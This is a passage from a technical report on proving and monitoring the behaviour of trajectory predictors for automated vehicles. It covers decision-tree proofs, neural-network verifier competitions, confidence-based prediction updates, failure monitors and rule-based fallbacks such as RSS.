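However, the printed formula reverses the inequality in the English text and omits the conditions that the car is stopped and pointing straight ahead. This may be a printing error, but a reader can't be sure which requirement Z3 rejected. GRIT's paper has a similar error, because the formula for its left-turn requirement names the other goal. A safety case should therefore include the exact formula that the solver checked, and someone who didn't write the formula should compare it with the English version.

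### Accuracy, and what the proofs leave out

Brewitt and colleagues compared GRIT with an LSTM, a neural network that processes the car's states one moment at a time. The LSTM was the most accurate overall, where accuracy is how often a method gave the true goal the highest probability. GRIT was about as accurate at two junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. The test data for each junction came from one recording, typically about 20 minutes long, so small differences may not be reliable. GRIT was also more accurate than IGP2, the same research group's inverse-planning system.

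OGRIT also came second to an LSTM, which assigned a higher probability to the true goal on average. Both papers suggest that the neural network benefits from using the car's earlier motion, while the trees mostly use its current state.

When OGRIT was trained on one set of roundabouts and tested on another, its trees used only one feature, the angle between the car and the goal. The LSTM was again more accurate. The proofs about hidden traffic don't apply to this version, because it has no feature for hidden traffic. Engineers should check that their accuracy results and their proofs describe the same model.

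The proofs take the features as given. If the vehicle's perception system places another car in the wrong lane, GRIT's guarantee for that lane applies to the wrong car. Even small errors can matter, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold. In the straight-on tree, a car in the correct lane has a likelihood of about 0.99 before the angle test, and 0.29 after it if the angle is just over 3° to the left.

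The proofs also assume that the list of goals is complete. Brewitt and colleagues excluded recorded cars that reached none of the marked goals. On the road, a driver might stop to drop off a passenger, but GRIT would still divide all the probability among the exits. The OGRIT paper suggests that future versions could report an unknown goal if none of the likelihoods is high.

Finally, neither system predicts a trajectory. At an on-ramp, a merging car may have only one reachable goal, and GRIT would give that goal a probability of 100% whichever car went first.

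### How neural-network verifiers work

In 2021, Brewitt and colleagues wrote that such proofs were not possible for deep neural networks because the networks are too complex and have too many parameters. Specialised verifiers have since improved. Their basic method is simple, and we can illustrate it with the requirement that an accelerating car's inferred desired speed be at least its current speed.

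Suppose a simple network infers the desired speed as v + 2a, where v is the current speed, between 15 and 35 m/s, and a is the acceleration, between 0.5 and 3 m/s². The desired speed then lies between 16 and 41 m/s. These limits don't prove the requirement, because 16 is less than 35. But the desired speed can't be 16 m/s when the current speed is 35 m/s, since it is that low only when the current speed is 15 m/s. A verifier that keeps the formula can subtract v and find that the desired speed exceeds the current speed by 2a, which is at least 1 m/s.

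Real networks are harder to verify because they are not linear. A common building block is the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input could be either positive or negative, no single linear formula is exact, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. When the resulting limits are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, one for a positive input and one for a negative input. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

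### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares these tools on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets. The table shows the share of problems that the best tool settled with a proof or a counterexample.

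| Networks | Size | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifying images into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% |
| Image classifiers that are hard to verify | Not stated | 60 | 63.3% |

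ACAS Xu is the closest to GRIT. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft. When researchers first checked these requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The original ACAS Xu work dates from 2017, so the statement in GRIT's paper was already too broad in 2021, at least for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. Current tools could probably verify a network that used GRIT's nine features.

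The LSTM that Brewitt and colleagues used for comparison is not large either. The layer sizes they give imply roughly 67,000 parameters, fewer than some of the component-life networks. The LSTM's structure may be a bigger obstacle than its size, because it repeats the same calculation at every time step and the limits can loosen each time. Several of the tools support recurrent networks like this one, but none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is recurrent.

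Requirements that involve running the same model more than once are also becoming less of a problem. GRIT's correct-lane requirement needs two runs of the same tree, one with the car in the correct lane and one with it outside that lane. The competition's older standard format could not express requirements that use one network more than once, but a version released in 2026 can. Some of the component-life problems already check a related property, that the output moves in the expected direction when an input changes.

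The 2021 statement is still mostly right in practice for large transformers. The competition's small image transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a trajectory predictor.

Many of the proofs about neural networks also cover much less than GRIT's. In the transformer problems, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range, and in another set, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. GRIT's proofs about lanes cover every possible speed, angle and distance. Verifiers can sometimes do this for neural networks too. Three tools settled all 12 problems about small control networks that had to meet a requirement throughout a bounded set of states, but these networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two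 to six inputs.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers for the tool that came fourth and one for the winner. In a safety case, a false proof would be worse than no answer. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to output proofs that others can check. Rounding is another problem, because a verifier may assume exact arithmetic, which the vehicle's computer doesn't perform.

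### When the network contains a solver

TGL, the game-based predictor by Geiger and Straehle, has two parts to verify. The first is the preference net, which infers desired speeds and other preferences. With hidden layers of 16 and 24 neurons, it is much smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so current tools could probably prove limits on its outputs. Clipping already guarantees that the desired speed stays within a range, so it would be more useful to prove that a small sensor error can change the inferred speed only slightly.

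The second part is the solver, which runs until it finds the best pair of paths, whereas verifiers usually analyse a fixed sequence of layers. The nearest example in the competition concerns electricity grids, where networks imitate an optimiser and the verifier checks how badly their answers can break the grid's limits. No optimiser runs inside those networks, so the results are weak evidence about TGL. The energy-based predictor by Diehl and colleagues may be easier to analyse because its solver always takes two steps, which makes it a fixed calculation.

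For TGL, a mathematical proof can replace some of the verifier's work. The solver finds the peak of a potential function, and the peak can't move far if the function curves down steeply in every direction. In the simplified merge with two drivers, raising one desired speed by 1 m/s changes the slope of the potential by 6. Once the merging order is fixed, the curvature is at least 6 in every direction, because each driver's speed penalty contributes 6 and the gap term can only increase it. The peak therefore moves by at most 6/6 = 1 m/s.

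This limit holds for all desired speeds in the simplified game, even when the solution lies at the edge of its region. Engineers could combine it with a proof about the preference net. If a 3 cm sensor error could change one inferred desired speed by at most 0.5 m/s and left the other preferences unchanged, neither predicted speed would change by more than 0.5 m/s, and neither predicted position would change by more than 1.5 m after three seconds.

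The full predictor is harder to verify because it chooses a position for every time step and infers both the penalty weights and the desired speeds. If those weights make the potential nearly flat in some direction, a small change in a preference could move the peak a long way. A useful limit on the trajectory would therefore require limits on the weights too.

### From a speed limit to a position limit

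The simplest case is a car with no others nearby. Geiger and Straehle's clipping rule can keep a highway driver's desired speed within about 4% of the car's current speed. At 30 m/s, the highest allowed desired speed is 31.2 m/s. If the car switches to that speed immediately, after seven seconds it is 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 m ahead of its constant-speed position. At the lowest allowed value, 30/1.04 or 28.8 m/s, it is 8.1 m behind. The predicted position is therefore within 8.4 m of the constant-speed position, and closer if the car changes speed gradually.

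The rule is looser for a merging car that the predictor expects to go second, so the limit on its position is looser too.

| Time | Highway car at 30 m/s, within 4% | Merging car at 22 m/s, up to 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.2 m either way | 4.4 m ahead |
| 3 s | 3.6 m either way | 13.2 m ahead |
| 7 s | 8.4 m either way | 30.8 m ahead |

These figures limit how far the forecast can be from steady driving, but if the real driver brakes hard, the forecast could still be wrong by much more than 8.4 m. To limit the actual error, engineers would also have to know that the driver's true desired speed is within the same range and that the driver reaches it as the model assumes. The forecast and the true position could then be at opposite ends of the range, 16.5 m apart after seven seconds.

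Other cars weaken the limit further. In the simplified merge, keeping a safe gap made each driver travel 0.5 m/s faster or slower than they wanted, which would add 3.5 m over seven seconds.

The calculation also applies only within one mode, so it does not limit the error if the predictor favours the wrong merging order.

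## Checking intermediate variables while the vehicle drives

Moments after each forecast, the vehicle can observe what the other driver did, which engineers can't know when they write a proof. If a merging driver brakes when the predictor gave braking a low probability, the software can rely less on the predictor's next forecast.

The simplest check in use is a range check, which would miss a plausible but wrong desired speed, such as 27 m/s for a driver who wants to drive at 33 m/s. To catch such an error, the software has to compare the behavior implied by the variable with the driver's actual behavior.

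### Confidence in the assumed model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, make this comparison for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. Their model assumes that the person is taking the shortest route to a known place. Each possible action u has a value Q(u), which is higher for steps that keep the total walk short. The probability of an action is

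P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′)),

where the sum covers all possible actions. If β is 0, every action is equally probable. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

Cognitive scientists usually interpret β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of how well the model explains the person's current motion. Someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but a model that doesn't include the spill explains the detour badly, so β should fall.

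The same method could apply to a merge. Suppose a driver can accelerate or brake, and the model values braking 1 unit lower. With β at 2.2, the probability of braking is e^(−2.2)/(1 + e^(−2.2)), or about 0.1. With β at 0, it is 0.5. The software starts with equal belief in the two values, and then the driver brakes. By Bayes' rule,

belief in high β = (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6.

The forecast averages over both values of β, weighted by belief, so it changes too.

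| What the driver has done | Belief in high β | Probability of braking next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Braked once | 1/6 | 0.43 |
| Braked twice | 1/26 | 0.48 |
| Accelerated twice | 0.76 | 0.19 |

Confidence falls faster than it recovers. After braking twice, the driver would have to accelerate six times to bring it back above one half.

A long run of expected behaviour can also make the belief too slow to change. After 20 accelerations in a row, the driver would have to brake eight times before the belief fell below one half. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities after each observation. If it moved a tenth of the way each time, the driver would have to brake only twice.

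The software can infer β and the person's goal together. If someone heads for a place that isn't on its list of goals, no listed goal explains the motion well, so the inferred β falls. GRIT, the decision-tree system, has no such signal for an unlisted goal.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone. They compared it with versions that fixed β at 0.05 or at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people avoided the spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to people. When people went to an unlisted goal, the distances were similar, but the drone that inferred β was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the tests are closer to avoiding a pedestrian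 who hasn't noticed the car than to merging.

### The collision bound and its assumptions

The drone uses the forecast to limit the risk of a collision at each future moment:

1. A calculation made in advance gives the largest distance by which the drone can stray from its planned position.
2. The planner marks every place where a person could touch the drone, allowing for that distance.
3. It adds up the predicted probability that the person will be in the marked area, and rejects the planned position if the total exceeds 1%.

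The total in the third step is an upper bound on the collision probability at that moment, not over the whole path. If the total is 0.8% at each of three moments, the bound for all three together could be as high as 2.4%. Fisac and colleagues use the largest single value, 0.8%, so the path passes the 1% limit. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) claim in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that their paths are collision-free "to a good approximation" with a probability the user chooses.

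Even the bound for a single moment assumes that the predicted distribution is right. A low β widens the distribution, but it does not prepare the vehicle for the worst case. In the merging example, with β at 0, the model assigns a probability of 1/1,024, well below 1%, to the driver braking in all of the next ten steps. Yet a driver who has decided to fall in behind might do so. The model underestimates this risk because it treats each action as independent of the others.

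Confidence can also stay high when an inferred preference is wrong. Drivers A and B, from the earlier section on what inferred variables mean, drive identically while the highway car holds its speed, so mistaking B for A does not lower β. If the automated vehicle then slows to 20 m/s, B drives at 24.15 m/s instead of the forecast 25.18 m/s. β can begin to fall only after this difference appears, when the vehicle has already acted on the wrong forecast.

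### Applying the method to traffic

A neural predictor may have no Q to multiply by β. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) therefore applies β to the output of Trajectron++, which it uses to predict a normal distribution over a driver's steering and acceleration. It divides the variance by β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1. If the minimum is 0.25, the lowest confidence doubles the standard deviation.

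Suppose a driver brakes three standard deviations harder than predicted. If the two values of β were equally likely beforehand, this one action cuts the belief in full confidence to about 6%. Nakamura and Bansal use the belief-weighted average of the two values, which is now 0.30, so the next forecast is about 1.8 times as wide.

They then discard the least probable actions and compute every position the car could reach with the remaining ones. In their main example, a driver makes an unexpected U-turn. With the confidence update, the automated vehicle detects a possible collision two seconds earlier and stops in time. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can stop in two seconds by decelerating at 5 m/s².

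This version needs only the forecast and the driver's next action, so it can monitor a predictor that has no named variables. That makes it closer to output testing than to the proposal to inspect latent variables. It computes reachable positions with a second neural network, which engineers would also have to verify.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) addresses drivers who react to the automated vehicle. Its system infers both β and a named variable for the driver's role. A leader chooses a path expecting the automated vehicle to respond, and a follower responds to the automated vehicle. The system then identifies unsafe situations, in which the vehicle could no longer avoid a collision if the driver took the worst of the actions still considered likely.

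At a roundabout, if the other driver appears to be a follower and the model fits well, the system stops guarding against sudden acceleration, so the vehicle can enter. If the model fits badly, the system goes back to guarding against everything the other car can physically do. On recorded traffic, this reportedly made the vehicle less cautious than traditional methods did. But if the system inferred the wrong role with high confidence, it would shrink the safety margin when the vehicle needs it, so the safety argument depends on the role being correct.

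Slow computation used to limit such methods. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) follows 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and updates the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, the rate fell to 11 times a second, still faster than the robot replanned.

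With several people in the room, however, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that anyone standing still would not move fast. This freed up space but made the robot less prepared for a person who suddenly sets off. They observed some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people's behavior.

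### Evidence attached to named latents

β falls only after someone does something unexpected. A different kind of monitor tries to recognise an unfamiliar situation beforehand. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, build one into a predictor that chooses among 64 possible trajectories. Its encoder produces three latents, each a list of four numbers, for the car's past motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. During training, separate decoders have to reconstruct the corresponding part of the input, which is what ties each latent to its name.

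For each latent, the network estimates how much similar training data there was for each trajectory and adds 1 to each estimate. These totals, called α, define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. With only two trajectories, totals of 90 and 10 would give the first a probability of 90%, and so would totals of 9 and 1, but with much less evidence. With 64 trajectories, a sum of 64 means there is no evidence. The predictor averages the totals from the three latents to make its forecast, and an engineer can inspect each latent's sum separately.

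Itkina and Kochenderfer tested two shifts between training and test data on nuScenes. First, they trained on cars that had moved less than 10 m in the past second and tested on faster ones. Second, they trained on roads in Singapore without roundabouts and tested on scenes with roundabouts in Boston, where people also drive on the other side of the road. The table gives the probability that a familiar case scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

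| Monitor | Faster cars | Different roads |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three named latents | 0.955 | 0.838 |
| Evidence from one unnamed latent | 0.919 | 0.756 |
| Agreement among ten networks | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| Probability that five networks give the top trajectory | 0.218 | 0.786 |

The named latents did best on both shifts, but they led the next best method by only 0.036 for speed and 0.052 for roads. The 0.218 means that the five networks were usually more confident about the unfamiliar fast cars than about the familiar slow ones, so it is risky to rely on a predictor's stated probabilities.

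The names may not be the reason for the improvement. Training a network to reconstruct its input can itself improve this kind of detection, and the version with one latent had no decoders. Leakage is also possible because all three branches receive the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. Evidence from the road latent also fell for fast cars. Itkina and Kochenderfer suggest that fast cars tend to be on different kinds of roads, but the latent could also be responding directly to speed.

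The monitor made the forecasts slightly less accurate than those of the original predictor. The average displacement error of the most likely trajectory rose from 4.33 to 4.71 m in the speed experiment and from 4.73 to 4.82 m in the road experiment.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor is poor at detecting wrong forecasts in familiar scenes. On familiar data, the evidence for the chosen trajectory ranked a correct choice above an incorrect one only 62% of the time in the speed experiment and 58% in the road experiment. A vehicle could use this monitor to slow down at its first roundabout, but it would get little warning of a wrong forecast at an ordinary ramp.

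### Monitors that watch the consequences

Many wrong forecasts are harmless. For example, if a car turns away from the automated vehicle's lane when the predictor expected it to go straight, the vehicle doesn't need to brake. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that ignores such errors by using the planning cost, a number that rises when the vehicle is closer to a collision or otherwise driving badly.

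The planner already samples possible futures from the predictor and computes the cost of each. The monitor sorts these costs and compares them with the cost of what actually happens. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as nearly all the predicted ones.

Suppose an alarm sounds only when the actual cost is at least as high as all 59 samples from the predicted distribution. If the actual cost is outside the top 5% of that distribution, a false alarm requires all 59 samples to fall outside the top 5% too, so its probability is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The corresponding limit on missed failures is 95.2%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so engineers can get a strong guarantee about only one of them. "Failure" here means a cost that the predictor considered improbable, which may differ from what a person would call dangerous.

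Farid and colleagues compared the monitor with several others on 2,568 forecasts by Trajectron++. People had labelled 3.5% of these forecasts as harmful errors. The table shows four of the six methods, each at its best setting.

| What triggers the alarm | False alarms | Missed harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost much higher than predicted | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Little time left before a collision at current speeds | 17.3% | 13.7% |
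| A collision is possible if the other driver does the worst | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| The other driver does something improbable | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The cost monitor best balanced catching harmful forecasts against raising false alarms, but most of its alarms would still be false. About 90 of the forecasts were harmful and 2,480 were not, so its detection and false-alarm rates imply roughly 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones.

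The method in the last row did worst. Like the update of β, it responds to improbable behaviour. In a separate test on collision-free recordings of human drivers, it flagged 58.5% of the forecasts, while the cost monitor flagged about 5 or 6%. This suggests that a vehicle shouldn't brake hard whenever β falls. Widening the forecast is a milder response, because the vehicle changes its plan only if the wider forecast overlaps with its path.

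A disadvantage of the cost monitor is that it has to wait until the situation has become worse than predicted. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead estimate a calibrated probability that a vehicle will stay safe over a number of future camera frames. Their system uses latents, but these don't need names because engineers check only the final probability. They tested it on simulated and model racing cars and on a pole-balancing task, none of which involves predicting traffic.

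*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks the automated vehicle's own planned path. Its network uses the path and the camera images to estimate whether the path needs correcting. If so, it shifts the path in a direction learned from human driving. With 34 million parameters, the network adds little computing time, and the paper reports better scores on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. A wrong forecast of a merging car would affect this check only if it led to a poor plan. However, the checker is itself a learned network, and the method does not guarantee that a corrected path is safe.

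These studies don't show whether watching latents works better than watching outputs. Itkina and Kochenderfer measured how well their monitor recognised unfamiliar scenes, whereas Farid and colleagues measured how well theirs caught harmful errors and did not compare it with a latent monitor. The two-second gain that Nakamura and Bansal reported is for a single U-turn.

A fair test would run both kinds of monitor on the same predictor during the same drives and compare their false alarms, missed errors and seconds of warning. The latent monitor might warn earlier, since a roundabout is visible before anyone enters it, but the cost monitor would probably raise fewer false alarms. If so, a vehicle could slow down slightly when the latent monitor raises an alarm and start an emergency response when the cost monitor does.

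### Fallbacks that ignore the prediction

The vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm. It can fall back on rules that don't use the predictor, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by the company Mobileye. RSS requires the vehicle to keep distances that are safe as long as other road users stay within stated limits, for example on how hard they brake.

A simplified version of its rule for following another car shows what the fallback needs to know. Suppose a car has merged ahead of the automated vehicle and both are doing 23 m/s. The car in front might brake at up to 8 m/s². The automated vehicle takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The distance it needs is

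23 × 0.5 + 23²/(2 × 4) − 23²/(2 × 8) ≈ 45 m.

This calculation uses no desired speed, goal or β. Engineers have to verify the measured distance and speeds, the response time and the brakes, all of which they can test directly. They also have to justify the limit of 8 m/s² for the other car. If the rule applies at all times and can overrule the planner, a wrong forecast may make the ride slower or less comfortable, but the vehicle still keeps its distance. In the cyclist test described earlier, a similar rule-based system stopped the car after the learned planner had chosen dangerous paths.

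This approach makes the vehicle more cautious. If a reliable predictor could rule out the car in front braking harder than 4 m/s², the same calculation would require a gap of only 11.5 m. When two vehicles start side by side, opening a 45 m gap takes 15 seconds at a speed difference of 3 m/s, and on a busy highway another car may move into the gap before then. Guarding against every possible action is even more cautious. Tian and colleagues say that such monitors intervene so often that they stop a vehicle from making progress, and the version in Farid and colleagues' comparison raised nearly three times as many false alarms as the cost monitor.

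How much the fallback reduces the need for verification depends on when it acts. If it takes over only after an alarm, the safety case also depends on the monitor, and even the best one in that comparison missed about one harmful error in thirteen. If inferred variables relax the fallback's limits, as in Tian and colleagues' system, engineers have to show that those variables are right. A fallback that is always active avoids both problems but makes the vehicle drive cautiously even when the predictor is correct.

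### Using the alarms after the drive

A manufacturer can also collect alarms from many vehicles and use them to update its safety case. For example, it could count how often a merging car settles at a speed well above its inferred desired speed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a way to update a safety case using any measure of safety performance. In this method, confidence in the relevant claim rises gradually while no violations occur and drops promptly when one does.

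The method was demonstrated in simulation on a function that detects traffic cones at construction sites. It is designed to react quickly to violations rather than to perform an exact Bayesian calculation, so an engineer should treat its output as a signal to investigate, not as the probability that the claim is true.
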